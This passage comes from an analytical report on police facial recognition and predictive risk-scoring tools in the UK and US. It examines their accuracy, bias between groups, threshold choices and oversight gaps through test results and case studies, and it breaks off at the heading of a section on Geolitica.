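Local officials who oversee the police also objected. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". They knew of no case in which the bias had caused harm, but attributed this to luck rather than design. They called for robust, independent assessment of such tools before deployment.

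### The case for keeping the search in use

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. Police must treat its results as intelligence rather than evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both inspect a potential match and find corroboration before acting on it. These rules existed before the laboratory's test, and the department says they reduce the risk of police investigating the wrong person. After the test, police reissued their guidance and training. The Home Office also asked the inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone.

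The search can also be very useful for identifying suspects, missing people and the dead. In the Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), officials said that it could identify a suspect in minutes rather than about 14 days. A force that switched it off, or set a threshold too strict for its images, would lose some of these identifications, and victims of crime would be among those harmed. The police chiefs' objection to the higher threshold is therefore reasonable in principle, but they needed to show that the extra leads were worth having.

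The argument about human checks has less evidence behind it. The laboratory excluded operators' decisions from its test, so its results cannot show how many false candidates operators reject. Rejecting them is also hard, because the software picks candidates for their resemblance to the suspect. Inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a result was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

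Police chiefs' documents recorded that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but the count would not include people officers questioned and then ruled out. Officers may also never learn that a mistaken arrest began with a biased search.

The Home Office said the bias arose in "a limited set of circumstances". At the thresholds that match its description of the operational setting, those circumstances appear to include any search for someone who is not in the archive. Such searches may well be common, and police can't know in advance which ones they are.

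### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office could probably have reduced the bias without changing supplier. Cognitec's marketing manager told Biometric Update that several upgrades since the police's version had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", but the company has a commercial interest in saying so, and the laboratory tested only the old version. The department instead chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a planned national face-matching service. Officials explained in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that they had held an open competition and that the selection criteria included each algorithm's performance in the department's own test environment.

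The National Physical Laboratory then ran Idemia's algorithm on the photographs it had used for Cognitec's. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the algorithm therefore found the right person in all 3,513 searches where the archive had a picture, and returned no candidate in the 3,914 where it did not. It made no errors at these thresholds, so error rates did not differ between groups.

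Differences appeared outside that range, but they were smaller than Cognitec's. A fair comparison uses settings where the two algorithms make a similar number of mistakes overall.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

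The differences between groups for Idemia at this setting were not statistically significant. At a much stricter threshold of 7,727, it identified 90% of Black women and 95% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. The Home Office spokesperson's claim that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias" is therefore true only at some settings.

A perfect score also suggests that the test was too easy to find the algorithm's limits. The highest scores for wrong matches would rise in a much larger archive, and the laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Reducing the false positive rate from 10% to 1% required raising the threshold by about 480 points, from 1,860 to 2,343. If every further tenfold reduction takes the same increase, a threshold of 3,500 would return a false candidate in about 0.4% of searches of an archive 100 times as large. This extrapolates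 well beyond the data and ignores the different mix of people, but it suggests that the size of the archive alone would not make the results unreliable.

Poor images are probably a bigger problem, and the test included few of them. The laboratory warned that scores can shift with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold. If true matches from blurred stills often score below 3,500, forces will get few leads at that setting and will have the same reason to complain as in 2024.

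The Home Office planned an operational test of the new algorithm for early 2026, followed by an evaluation, and expected it to enter service that year. According to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, the national service could later support searches from officers' phones, although the Home Office said it had no plans to introduce phone searches nationally. Officers using phones photograph someone on the spot, so a false match would directly affect that person.

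The Home Office intends to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and to monitor accuracy and fairness in use. But it says police can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The Home Office promised an independent oversight body in its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Unless that body gains a say over thresholds, police chiefs could again lower a threshold because forces want more leads.

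## Identifying people in the street

Facial recognition in the street gives officers a result while the person is still in front of them. Photo-archive searches usually happen after a crime, when investigators have time to look for other evidence. Live cameras check everyone who walks past, whereas a phone app lets an officer photograph one person and search for that face in a stored collection. According to Policing Insight, the app used by officers in South Wales and Gwent searches a police watchlist. US immigration agents use an app that searches hundreds of millions of images.

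### How conditions and database size affect errors

A live system has to find each face in moving video before comparing it with a watchlist. Weak light and shadows hide features, and a turned head changes their apparent shape. A distant face may cover too few pixels to be useful. These problems mostly lower the score of a true match, so the system misses someone on the watchlist. They can also cause false alerts, especially when the watchlist picture is poor.

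A larger collection mainly increases false matches, and the increase can be large for a national database. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's live system with 180,000 images and saw a false alert on about one in 2,000 walks past the camera at a threshold of 60. If every image carried the same risk of a false match, a search of 200 million images at that threshold would return the wrong person about 40% of the time when the right person was not in the collection.

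A stricter threshold can offset this, but it also lowers the recognition rate. The laboratory found that raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alert rate. Returning to one false match in 2,000 would therefore mean raising the threshold by about 35 more points, to 95 on a scale of 100. In the test, the recognition rate had already fallen to 83% at a threshold of 63. This is a rough extrapolation, and the US app uses another company's software, but any supplier has to make the same trade-off.

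In a phone search, the officer stands close to the person and can retake a blurred picture. True matches should therefore score higher, which makes a stricter threshold practical. However, a frightened or restrained person may not look at the camera, and if the person is not in the database, any match is wrong.

The laboratory notes that a false alert may log a watchlisted person as having been at the camera's location when they were not there. A phone app that records where each photograph was taken could create the same kind of error.

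### What Mobile Fortify searches and returns

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, to identify people they meet. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app, and both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed the app, based on leaked emails. The app's face search uses a CBP system that normally photographs travellers as they enter or leave the country.

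Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes how the app works, based on an internal privacy document. An agent photographs the person's face, and the app attaches the location and searches CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the search finds no match, the agent can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera, and the app checks them against a separate DHS database. A match can return a name, date of birth, immigration file number and family relationships, as well as "possible" citizenship status and "possible" visa overstay. According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, a match can also return nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

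The manuals put the collection at 200 million images, but Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. A single search may cover only part of those databases. Even the smaller figure is about 100,000 times the size of a typical Essex Police watchlist.

### Why a match does not verify someone's status

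ICE documents say that officers use the technology to "verify" identity and immigration status. In face recognition, verification normally means comparing a photograph with the picture of one named person, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) distinguishes this from identification, which searches a whole gallery for an unknown face. Mobile Fortify's face search is identification, so it can falsely match a person to anyone in the database who looks similar, whereas a passport check can falsely match a traveller only to the passport's owner.

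Even a correct match does not establish that the government can deport someone, because the matched record may be incomplete or out of date. For example, an old visa record may not show that its holder later became a citizen. Agents may not account for this, even though the list of results includes the word "possible".

*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a statement saying that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. They reportedly said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was an alien. Biometric Update also reports that agents have sometimes treated a match as definitive when people showed proof of citizenship. A policy like this removes the check most likely to catch a false match or a mistaken record.

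### Missing assessments and unknown error rates

DHS completed a privacy threshold analysis of Mobile Fortify in February 2025, and agents began using the app that spring. A threshold analysis is a short screening document used to determine whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The privacy officers of both agencies concluded that the app required a full assessment and a public notice about the records it creates. ICE did not publish a separate assessment.

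The agency pointed instead to a 2019 assessment of its Enforcement Integrated Database. That assessment covers biometric data about people already known to ICE, whereas agents use Mobile Fortify on people they may know nothing about. Agents don't have to tell people about the search or let them refuse it. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people for whom the search found no match. On 25 November 2025 a coalition led by the privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote to the department's chief privacy officer. EPIC summarised the letter as demanding that ICE immediately stop using face recognition in the field.

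The department's public AI inventory listed several safeguards as unfinished after the app was already in use. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, these included an AI impact assessment, an independent review, continuing monitoring and an appeal process. They are more relevant to how often the app is wrong than a privacy assessment, which would not have measured that. Federal rules gave agencies until April 2026 to complete such work.

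The inventory lists the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC software for British police, including for phone searches, but the test results cannot validate Mobile Fortify. The test used a far smaller collection of images, and the American app may run a different version of the software at a different threshold.

By January 2026 agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, according to officials cited in MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026). A briefing by the legal group Just Futures Law (2026) cites a 404 Media report that the app misidentified one woman twice. This case shows that serious errors happen, but an error rate cannot be calculated from it. A false match rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 wrong results in 100,000 searches, and most of them might never reach a court or a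 journalist.

MEAWW reported that ICE adopted the app to increase arrests and reduce mistakes. The app could plausibly reduce mistakes, because without it an agent might hold someone for hours while colleagues look for records, or might rely on a forged document. A correct match to a citizen's record could also end a stop quickly. But to show that the app reduces mistakes overall, ICE would have to compare wrongful detentions with and without it, and count the people agents would not have detained without a match.

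### The version for local police

ICE can authorise state and local officers to do some immigration work under the 287(g) programme. By early 2026 it had more than 1,300 agreements with over 1,100 agencies. A second privacy document describes an app for these officers, the Task Force Module. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025 but also describes the project as still in development when ICE's privacy office approved it the next day. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates the release of CBP's app for state and local police to 4 November.

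The local version searches more than 250 million DHS and State Department records but returns much less information to the officer. The officer receives a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency. This limits how much personal data reaches local police, but an officer who receives no photograph cannot compare the two faces and depends on ICE to notice a false match.

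In February 2026, Just Futures Law found it unclear whether any police department was using the app, which had disappeared from Google's app store. Four months later, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to offer the technology to potentially more than 1,000 agencies. On 19 June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some local police already had it.

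ICE's privacy office had decided that existing assessments covered the local version for three years, unless its collection or use of personal data changed. Senators including Ed Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify and to answer questions about its testing and accuracy. Other members of Congress introduced bills to restrict or ban such searches.

### Essex Police's live cameras

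Essex Police began regularly using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. In *Equality impact assessment*, Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings (2026) writes that no national standard for such software existed, so each force had to ask its supplier for independent test results. Essex also ran its own two-day test in July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force chose a stricter threshold of 55.

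Essex Police's early evidence on bias was weak. Corsight said NIST had found that its algorithm had one of the smallest differences between groups, but Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the company's figures. In an earlier assessment, Essex said a threshold of 0.6 or above would treat groups fairly. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software, which Essex did not use.

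By 26 August 2025 the force had carried out at least 76 deployments. It recorded about 2.59 million faces, 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. About 99% of its alerts were correct, with one false alert for roughly every 650,000 faces. The laboratory's later results suggest that a watchlist of similar length would produce about one false alert for every 57,000 faces, or around 45 for the 2.59 million.

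Several things could explain the difference. The laboratory's estimate comes from only seven false alerts, and its participants included a much larger share of Black people than most Essex crowds probably do. The cameras may also have counted some passers-by more than once. The force's low figure is encouraging, but less reliable than one from a test in which someone independently records who walked past.

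Essex has also published conflicting figures. An Essex Police web page gives the same four false alerts and 76 deployments but only "more than 108,000" faces. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* had reported 383,356 match attempts in the first 38 deployments, which is hard to reconcile with that total. The page also equates a false alert risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one in 57,000, although the two differ by a factor of about 100. The first figure matches the laboratory's result for a list of 180,000 images, and the second matches its estimate for a list of 1,800.

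### What caused the false alerts

The first false alert came in Southend on 19 October 2024, after someone uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph. Corsight changed the software to reject such images, but on 18 August 2025 the system accepted another tiny image, of 1.9 kilobytes, and produced a second false alert.

A third followed on 23 August. Jennings says the watchlist image was of reasonable quality, though its file size was nine kilobytes, far below the recommended 100. The similarity score was 55.19, just over the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented the alert.

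The fourth error occurred on 26 August, when the system matched a passer-by with a 216-kilobyte side-on picture of a missing child. The match scored 75.46, although the laboratory saw no false alerts above 61 in its own test. The laboratory's watchlist contained only custody-style photographs, so the test could not show how the software would handle profile views and family snapshots. Essex's web page attributes all four errors to poor-quality images, but this file was more than twice the recommended size. A minimum file size or face size would not necessarily exclude a sharp picture taken from a bad angle.

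After the Southend error, officers reran that day's footage at a threshold of 40. The software had correctly identified four people during the deployment, and the rerun found four more who appeared to be on the watchlist. The system may therefore have missed half of the wanted people who walked past the cameras that day, but nobody confirmed the identities of the additional four, and eight people are too few for a reliable estimate.

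### Two tests of the same software

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Essex's equipment in February 2025, six months after regular deployments began. They recruited 188 actors to walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were running. They published their report on 12 March 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's test instead used police video recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022. The table compares the two designs and their main results.

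| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 people from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 walks |
| Video | Live, from Essex's cameras | Recorded in 2022 |
| Season | February | July and August |
| Watchlisted people recognised at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| False alerts | 6 in the study | 7 at threshold 55 |
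| Recognition of Black compared with white people | About 10 percentage points higher | About 3 percentage points higher |
| Was the ethnic difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Both studies found that false alerts were rare and that the software recognised Black men best, but their estimates of how many wanted people it finds differ sharply. If the Cambridge figure is closer to Essex's normal performance, the force probably missed about as many people on its watchlists as the 350 it correctly identified.

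The Cambridge result is better evidence of what Essex's cameras could do in February 2025, because the researchers used the force's own equipment in an Essex town centre. The laboratory test had more participants and a much longer watchlist, and other teams can repeat it on the same video. Sunny weather and same-day photographs probably raised its recognition rate. Differences in the cameras, their position or the software version could also have contributed, but nobody has established which factor mattered most.

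In November 2025 the county's independent Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised Essex Police to bring the two research teams together to explain the difference. The force's public explanation, *Live Facial Recognition* (Essex Police, 2026), says only that both studies found a high level of performance. It does not mention that one found that the cameras missed about half the people they should have recognised.

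### Were the cameras biased?

The main ethnic difference was that the software was more likely to correctly match a wanted Black person walking past the cameras than a wanted white person. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that this warranted further investigation. The difference could lead to unequal enforcement of the law, though it does not mean that the software wrongly matched more Black people.

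The laboratory's result does not rule out such a difference. At threshold 55 the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the variation across all six groups of ethnicity and sex could be due to chance. Recognition rates also cannot differ much between groups when a system recognises nearly everyone. In harder conditions, where many true matches score close to the threshold, the same small difference in scores could produce a much larger gap in recognition.

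False alerts also showed some evidence of bias. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, although Black participants accounted for 23.8% of observations. The researchers called this finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If the six errors were independent, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But they may not have been, since one person who happens to resemble someone on the watchlist can trigger several alerts. In the laboratory's test, three people accounted for all seven false alerts at threshold 55.

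The laboratory found a clearer pattern at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 50, with 180,000 images, the false alert rate was 1.7% for Black people, 0.2% for Asian people and zero for white people, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. Essex Police's statement that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification is therefore too broad. It more fairly describes the laboratory's findings at 55, where there were too few errors to compare groups reliably.

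Essex Police says its records show no ethnic disparity after an alert, intervention or arrest. But these records leave out people the cameras missed. The force also does not routinely collect demographic data about its watchlists, so it cannot compare the people it finds with the people it is looking for. Its new quarterly reviews of alerts will have the same limitation unless it starts collecting this data.

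### Choosing a threshold after the tests

The Cambridge researchers concluded that Essex could safely lower its threshold, but Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need. He said a setting of 51 would identify 1.7% more people but increase false alarms by 0.23%, which was not necessarily worthwhile.

The second figure appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 images. With Essex's usual list of about 2,000, the increase would be closer to one false alert per 40,000 faces, or slightly less than one in an average deployment. If ten wanted people walked past during that deployment, the lower setting would find only about 0.2 more of them. Taylor's advice is therefore reasonable on the laboratory's figures. The case for a lower threshold would be stronger if false alerts were as rare as Essex's records suggest,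 or if many true matches in the field scored just below 55.

Essex kept the threshold at 55 but raised the minimum size for recognising a passing face from 50 to 60 pixels. It also required faces in watchlist pictures to be at least 100 pixels wide. These changes should prevent some false alerts, but the higher minimum for passing faces could also make the cameras miss people who never come close enough.

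### The pause and the return to use

Essex stopped its deployments after 26 August 2025, but the public learned of this only in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office published an audit of the force. The regulator said Essex had paused after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. It gave the force a "reasonable" assurance rating for its data protection practices in live facial recognition, but that rating did not measure the software's accuracy.

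The force has given more than one reason for the pause. According to Jennings's assessment, the force stopped on 26 August to investigate that month's three false alerts. The same document also lists the pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge findings, as does the force's public explanation from May 2026. Both the alerts and the findings may have contributed. The pause came about a year after regular use began, and the force had scanned more than two million faces before it had the results of both independent tests.

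Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. By late July, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, they had carried out 22 deployments and scanned 353,000 faces, resulting in 173 alerts, 143 interventions, 57 arrests and no false matches. However, one entry in the force's published list of deployments records an "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alerts. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, but the entry does not explain what happened.

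The cameras now produce about one correct alert for every 2,000 faces, compared with one in 7,400 before the pause. They may be recognising more of the people on the watchlist, but the increase could also reflect better-chosen locations, more relevant watchlists or a change in how the system counts faces. Corsight says it has reduced the difference in recognition between groups, so the software now in use may not be the version that either team tested. Another trial with volunteers, using the software and settings now used in Essex, would show whether recognition has improved.

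### The Croydon pilot

The Metropolitan Police reported more than 170 arrests during its Croydon pilot, or one every 35 minutes, which suggests that the cameras operated for about 100 hours. These figures do not include how many alerts officers received or how many were false. False alerts were very rare across London in 2024–25, so they were probably uncommon in Croydon too, but a force-wide figure from an earlier period cannot establish the pilot's false alert rate.

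The Met has not released its evaluation of the pilot. It could show how many wanted people the cameras missed, which offences led to the arrests, and how many of the people arrested officers would soon have found anyway. The offences matter because the force presents the cameras as a way to catch dangerous criminals. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026) argues that the Met mainly uses the cameras to make arrests for theft, and uses them disproportionately against Black people and others from ethnic minorities.

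The evaluation could also help explain the reported 10.5% fall in crime, but only if it compares Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras over the same six months and checks whether offenders moved to neighbouring streets.

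## Scoring people and forecasting crime

Some police software predicts future events. A risk score ranks people by how likely they seem to commit an offence, become a victim or go missing, and a crime forecast ranks places by how likely crime seems there. A two-year forecast of violence takes two years to check, whereas an officer can often check a face match within minutes. A force may use the score throughout those two years.

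### How a risk score is built

Developers choose a group of people and a past date, collect what agencies knew about each person on that date, and check whether a target event, such as a recorded offence, happened afterwards. They then fit a model by finding the combination of past records that best separates people who had the event from people who did not. The model scores people whose future is unknown, and the agency ranks them by score and decides how far down the list to act.

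Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for the UK's Ministry of Justice in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*. They studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 1 January 2015. They drew more than 1,500 variables from the records, including age, earlier offences and violence in prison. The model predicted whether a person would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence during the next nine years. The researchers reserved 15% of the people only for the final test, so the model could not do well just by memorising cases. The ministry describes the work as research, not an operational tool.

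The outcome a tool is meant to predict affects which of its predictions count as correct. If the outcome is a conviction, a "low risk" score for a violent person who is never caught counts as correct. If it is an arrest, so does a "high risk" score for an innocent person whom police arrest on a mistaken suspicion.

### Precision, calibration and area under the curve

Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 people into three bands, and 100 of them commit a serious violent offence in the next two years.

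| Band | People | Go on to offend | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| Low | 7,500 | 20 | 0.3% |

If police flag the high band, precision (positive predictive value) is 8%, and 460 of the 500 flags are wrong.

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match what happens. About 8% of people in the high band offend, so this tool is well calibrated if it gives them a probability of about 8%. If it gave them 80%, the ranking would be just as good, but officers would think each person was ten times as likely to offend as they were. Officers can make the same mistake with a score out of 100 if they read it as a probability when it is only a rank.

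The area under the curve (AUC) measures the ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, each term below multiplies the share of offenders in a band by the share of non-offenders they outrank:

AUC = 0.4 × 0.977 + 0.4 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.378 ≈ 0.81

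Many researchers would call an AUC of 0.81 good, yet 92% of the flags are wrong. The AUC compares one offender with one non-offender at a time, so it doesn't reflect that non-offenders outnumber offenders by 99 to one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people offended, with the same spread across the bands, the AUC would still be 0.81 but precision would rise from 8% to 49%.

For this reason Setchi and colleagues used a different curve, which plots precision against recall (the share of real cases found). The area under that curve for a random model equals the base rate. Their model for men scored 0.139 against a base rate of 0.045, so it ranked people much better than chance. The table shows its results on the people kept back for testing, at a cut-off matching the probation service's existing tool.

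| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of serious violence within nine years | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy of the model | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Precision | 18% | 4.5% |

About four in five of the flagged men and about 19 in 20 of the flagged women had no such conviction in the nine years. The flagged men were still four times as likely as the average man in the group to have one. That difference could help a probation service decide whom to supervise more closely, but it would be a poor reason to search or arrest anyone.

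### Avon and Somerset's scores

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes Bristol, has built one of Britain's largest collections of predictive models. Some of them drew on the Think Family Database, which the force created with Bristol City Council to help staff protect children. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* that the database has held information including police intelligence, housing status, mental health records, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. The national inquiry into child sexual abuse, IICSA, counted 35 datasets in it.

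The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reported that the database covers about 475,000 current and former residents. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, puts the coverage at over 90% of Bristol's population. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* gives a figure of about 55,000 families. Those families would need to average more than eight members to reach 475,000, so the council and the reporters are probably counting different things. For years, few residents knew about the database.

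Wilding and Burgess found at least 23 models, for risks ranging from burglary to failing to appear in court. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* puts the total at 40 to 50 models deployed since 2013, all developed by the force's own staff. One of the main tools, the Offender Management App, was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people.

### The two child-exploitation scores

The first of the two scores that the council later abandoned estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation. Insight Bristol (2019), the joint council and police data team, described the method in an application for a policing award. Its developers compared each child in the database with about 1,000 children whom the charity Barnardo's knew to be victims. The model used more than 90 indicators, such as going missing or missing school. It also linked two people if police records placed them at three or more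 of the same events, and a child's score rose with the number of risky associates. The final score was the higher of the model's result and a points total based on analysts' experience.

The team tested the model on the same Barnardo's children it had used to build it. The model flagged 94% of them, and they made up 69% of everyone it flagged. The application described the other 31% as children whose risk nobody had previously identified. That interpretation rules out false positives, because it treats every flagged child who wasn't a known victim as newly identified. A proper test would have kept some of the known victims out of the training data and had social workers assess a sample of the other flagged children without seeing their scores.

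The second score, for criminal exploitation, followed in 2019. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* says the score added up risk factors in police data, because there was no clearly defined group of exploited children on which to base a predictive model. The Bristol Cable reports that the score also used data on housing support, rent arrears and free school meals. Without a group of known cases, the team also had no obvious way to measure the score's accuracy.

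Social workers used the scores to decide which children needed support, and safeguarding leads in schools could see the scores through an app. Police received a weekly automated list of children at heightened risk of sexual exploitation.

The models then got worse. An independent review by the non-profit Social Finance found that police had wanted to score children across five council areas but could not reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. Staff noticed that vulnerable children were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than people who had committed burglaries.

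Social Finance found the wider database useful and said it could lead to quicker help for families, but called the risk models its "weakest element". The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. The council judged the models "not fit for operational use". The models were shut down in May 2023, according to a disclosure obtained for The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026). By then the sexual exploitation model was about seven years old and the criminal exploitation score about four. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept records explaining the decision. The council's current summary of the review lists the database's benefits but omits the criticism of the models.

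Gary Davies, who used to lead the data team, told Wilding and Burgess that the scores had little effect because staff did not understand or value them. In an award application, the team had written that risk scores "played a key role" in allocating support to families, in a year when key workers took on 243 cases. Staff may have lost faith in the scores between 2019 and 2023, which would make both accounts partly true. Nobody can now trace which children received or missed attention because of a score.

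### More than 36,000 performance scores

In response to records requests, the force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024. Wilding and Burgess gave the scores to Eticas, an independent company that audits AI. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision and that some results showed "genuinely poor predictive performance". For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by the burglary model went on to offend. Some models' results also shifted sharply, which Eticas said was not typical of well-governed models in operational use.

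A model with low precision can still be useful, as the probation study shows. If only one person in 500 commits a burglary, a list on which one in 12 does so is far better than chance. The force would need to publish base rates to make that argument. The sudden shifts are harder to defend, because they suggest that the same score could mean different things from one month to the next.

The force replied that it had never deployed some of the models, including the one for burglary. A spokesperson said the years of results came from an automated audit that kept running on an old file nobody had deleted. This is plausible. If it is true, the burglary model's errors affected no one, and the number of performance scores is a poor guide to how closely anyone was monitoring the models. The force said that a police expert in the subject reviews each model before deployment, and that staff update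 or turn off models with problems.

The latest figures for the Offender Management App, from July 2025, are better. The model identifies one in three people who go on to offend, and it is right about three in four of those it flags. The base rate is probably much higher here than for burglary. John Pegram, a Bristol campaigner who is preparing a legal challenge, learned that he had a profile but no score because police had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. If that rule applies to everyone, the model scores only people with a recent link to crime.

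The force's evidence on bias is weak. It released a screenshot of an app that compares the average scores of white people and people of colour and shows no significant difference. Eticas said the app did not test for discriminatory outcomes, because two groups can have the same average score while one receives far more false flags. The force's website says an ethics group reviews every data science product, presumably to find ethical issues, but the spokesperson said the group had never met because no model had raised potential ethical issues.

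In July 2025, the ICO ruled that Avon and Somerset Constabulary had broken freedom of information law by failing to respond to parts of a request about its reoffending model (*Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary*, 2025). The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models, about ten years after its ethics committee first discussed them. Andy Marsh, who as chief constable promised in 2019 to run every part of the force through predictive analytics, now heads the College of Policing.

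### England's national violence model

West Midlands Police led an earlier, Home Office-funded attempt to predict violence for several forces. The original model, described in a briefing by West Midlands Police (2019), would have scored everyone known to the participating forces on their risk of committing a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. The team believed that of every 100 people the model ranked as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would commit such an offence.

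Those figures were wrong. A March 2020 briefing quoted by Futurism said a coding error in how the training data was defined had made the original plan "unviable". West Midlands Police's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020) reported to the force's ethics committee that actual precision was "significantly lower". The team corrected the code and made the task easier by including repeat offenders and violence without weapons.

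About 1.9% of the roughly 400,000 people in the data were serious violent offenders under this broader definition. The team suggested that the new model might flag 2,000 people, at least 600 of whom would commit serious violence within two years. That would be about 16 times as many offenders as choosing at random would find, but up to 1,400 people would be wrongly flagged, and the list could miss more than 90% of the offenders.

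The team also proposed combining the model with an existing police list of 65 people, made to prevent knife crime. In a replication on past data, 24 of the 65 (37%) went on to commit serious violence. Of the 29 people the model also flagged, 13 (45%) did. With so few people, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Police who concentrated on the 29 would also have paid less attention to 11 of the 24 future offenders.

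In July 2020, after the coding error had ended the first version of the model, the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) reviewed the corrected version and unanimously advised the force to reject the project. Members did not see how the model would improve existing decisions or why the team considered it accurate enough. They also wanted safeguards against coercive or discriminatory treatment of young people, and said they had raised these concerns more than once. The model never went into use, and a later briefing by West Midlands Police (2022) lists it as paused.

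### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago's police began piloting a list of 426 people whom a model had identified as being at highest risk of gun violence. They sent the names to local commanders for preventive action before anyone had evaluated the list. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and looked for a change in the city's homicide trend.

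The pilot had no detectable effect on homicides across the city. People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. They also found that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names.

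Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year had been on the list. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is nearly 50 times the citywide rate, so the model had found a group in real danger, though the estimate rests on very few deaths. But the list left out more than 99% of the victims, so even a perfect intervention with everyone on it would have prevented only three deaths.

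The police said that later versions of the model were better. By then they had expanded the scoring to nearly 400,000 people. They stopped using it in November 2019.

### Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield

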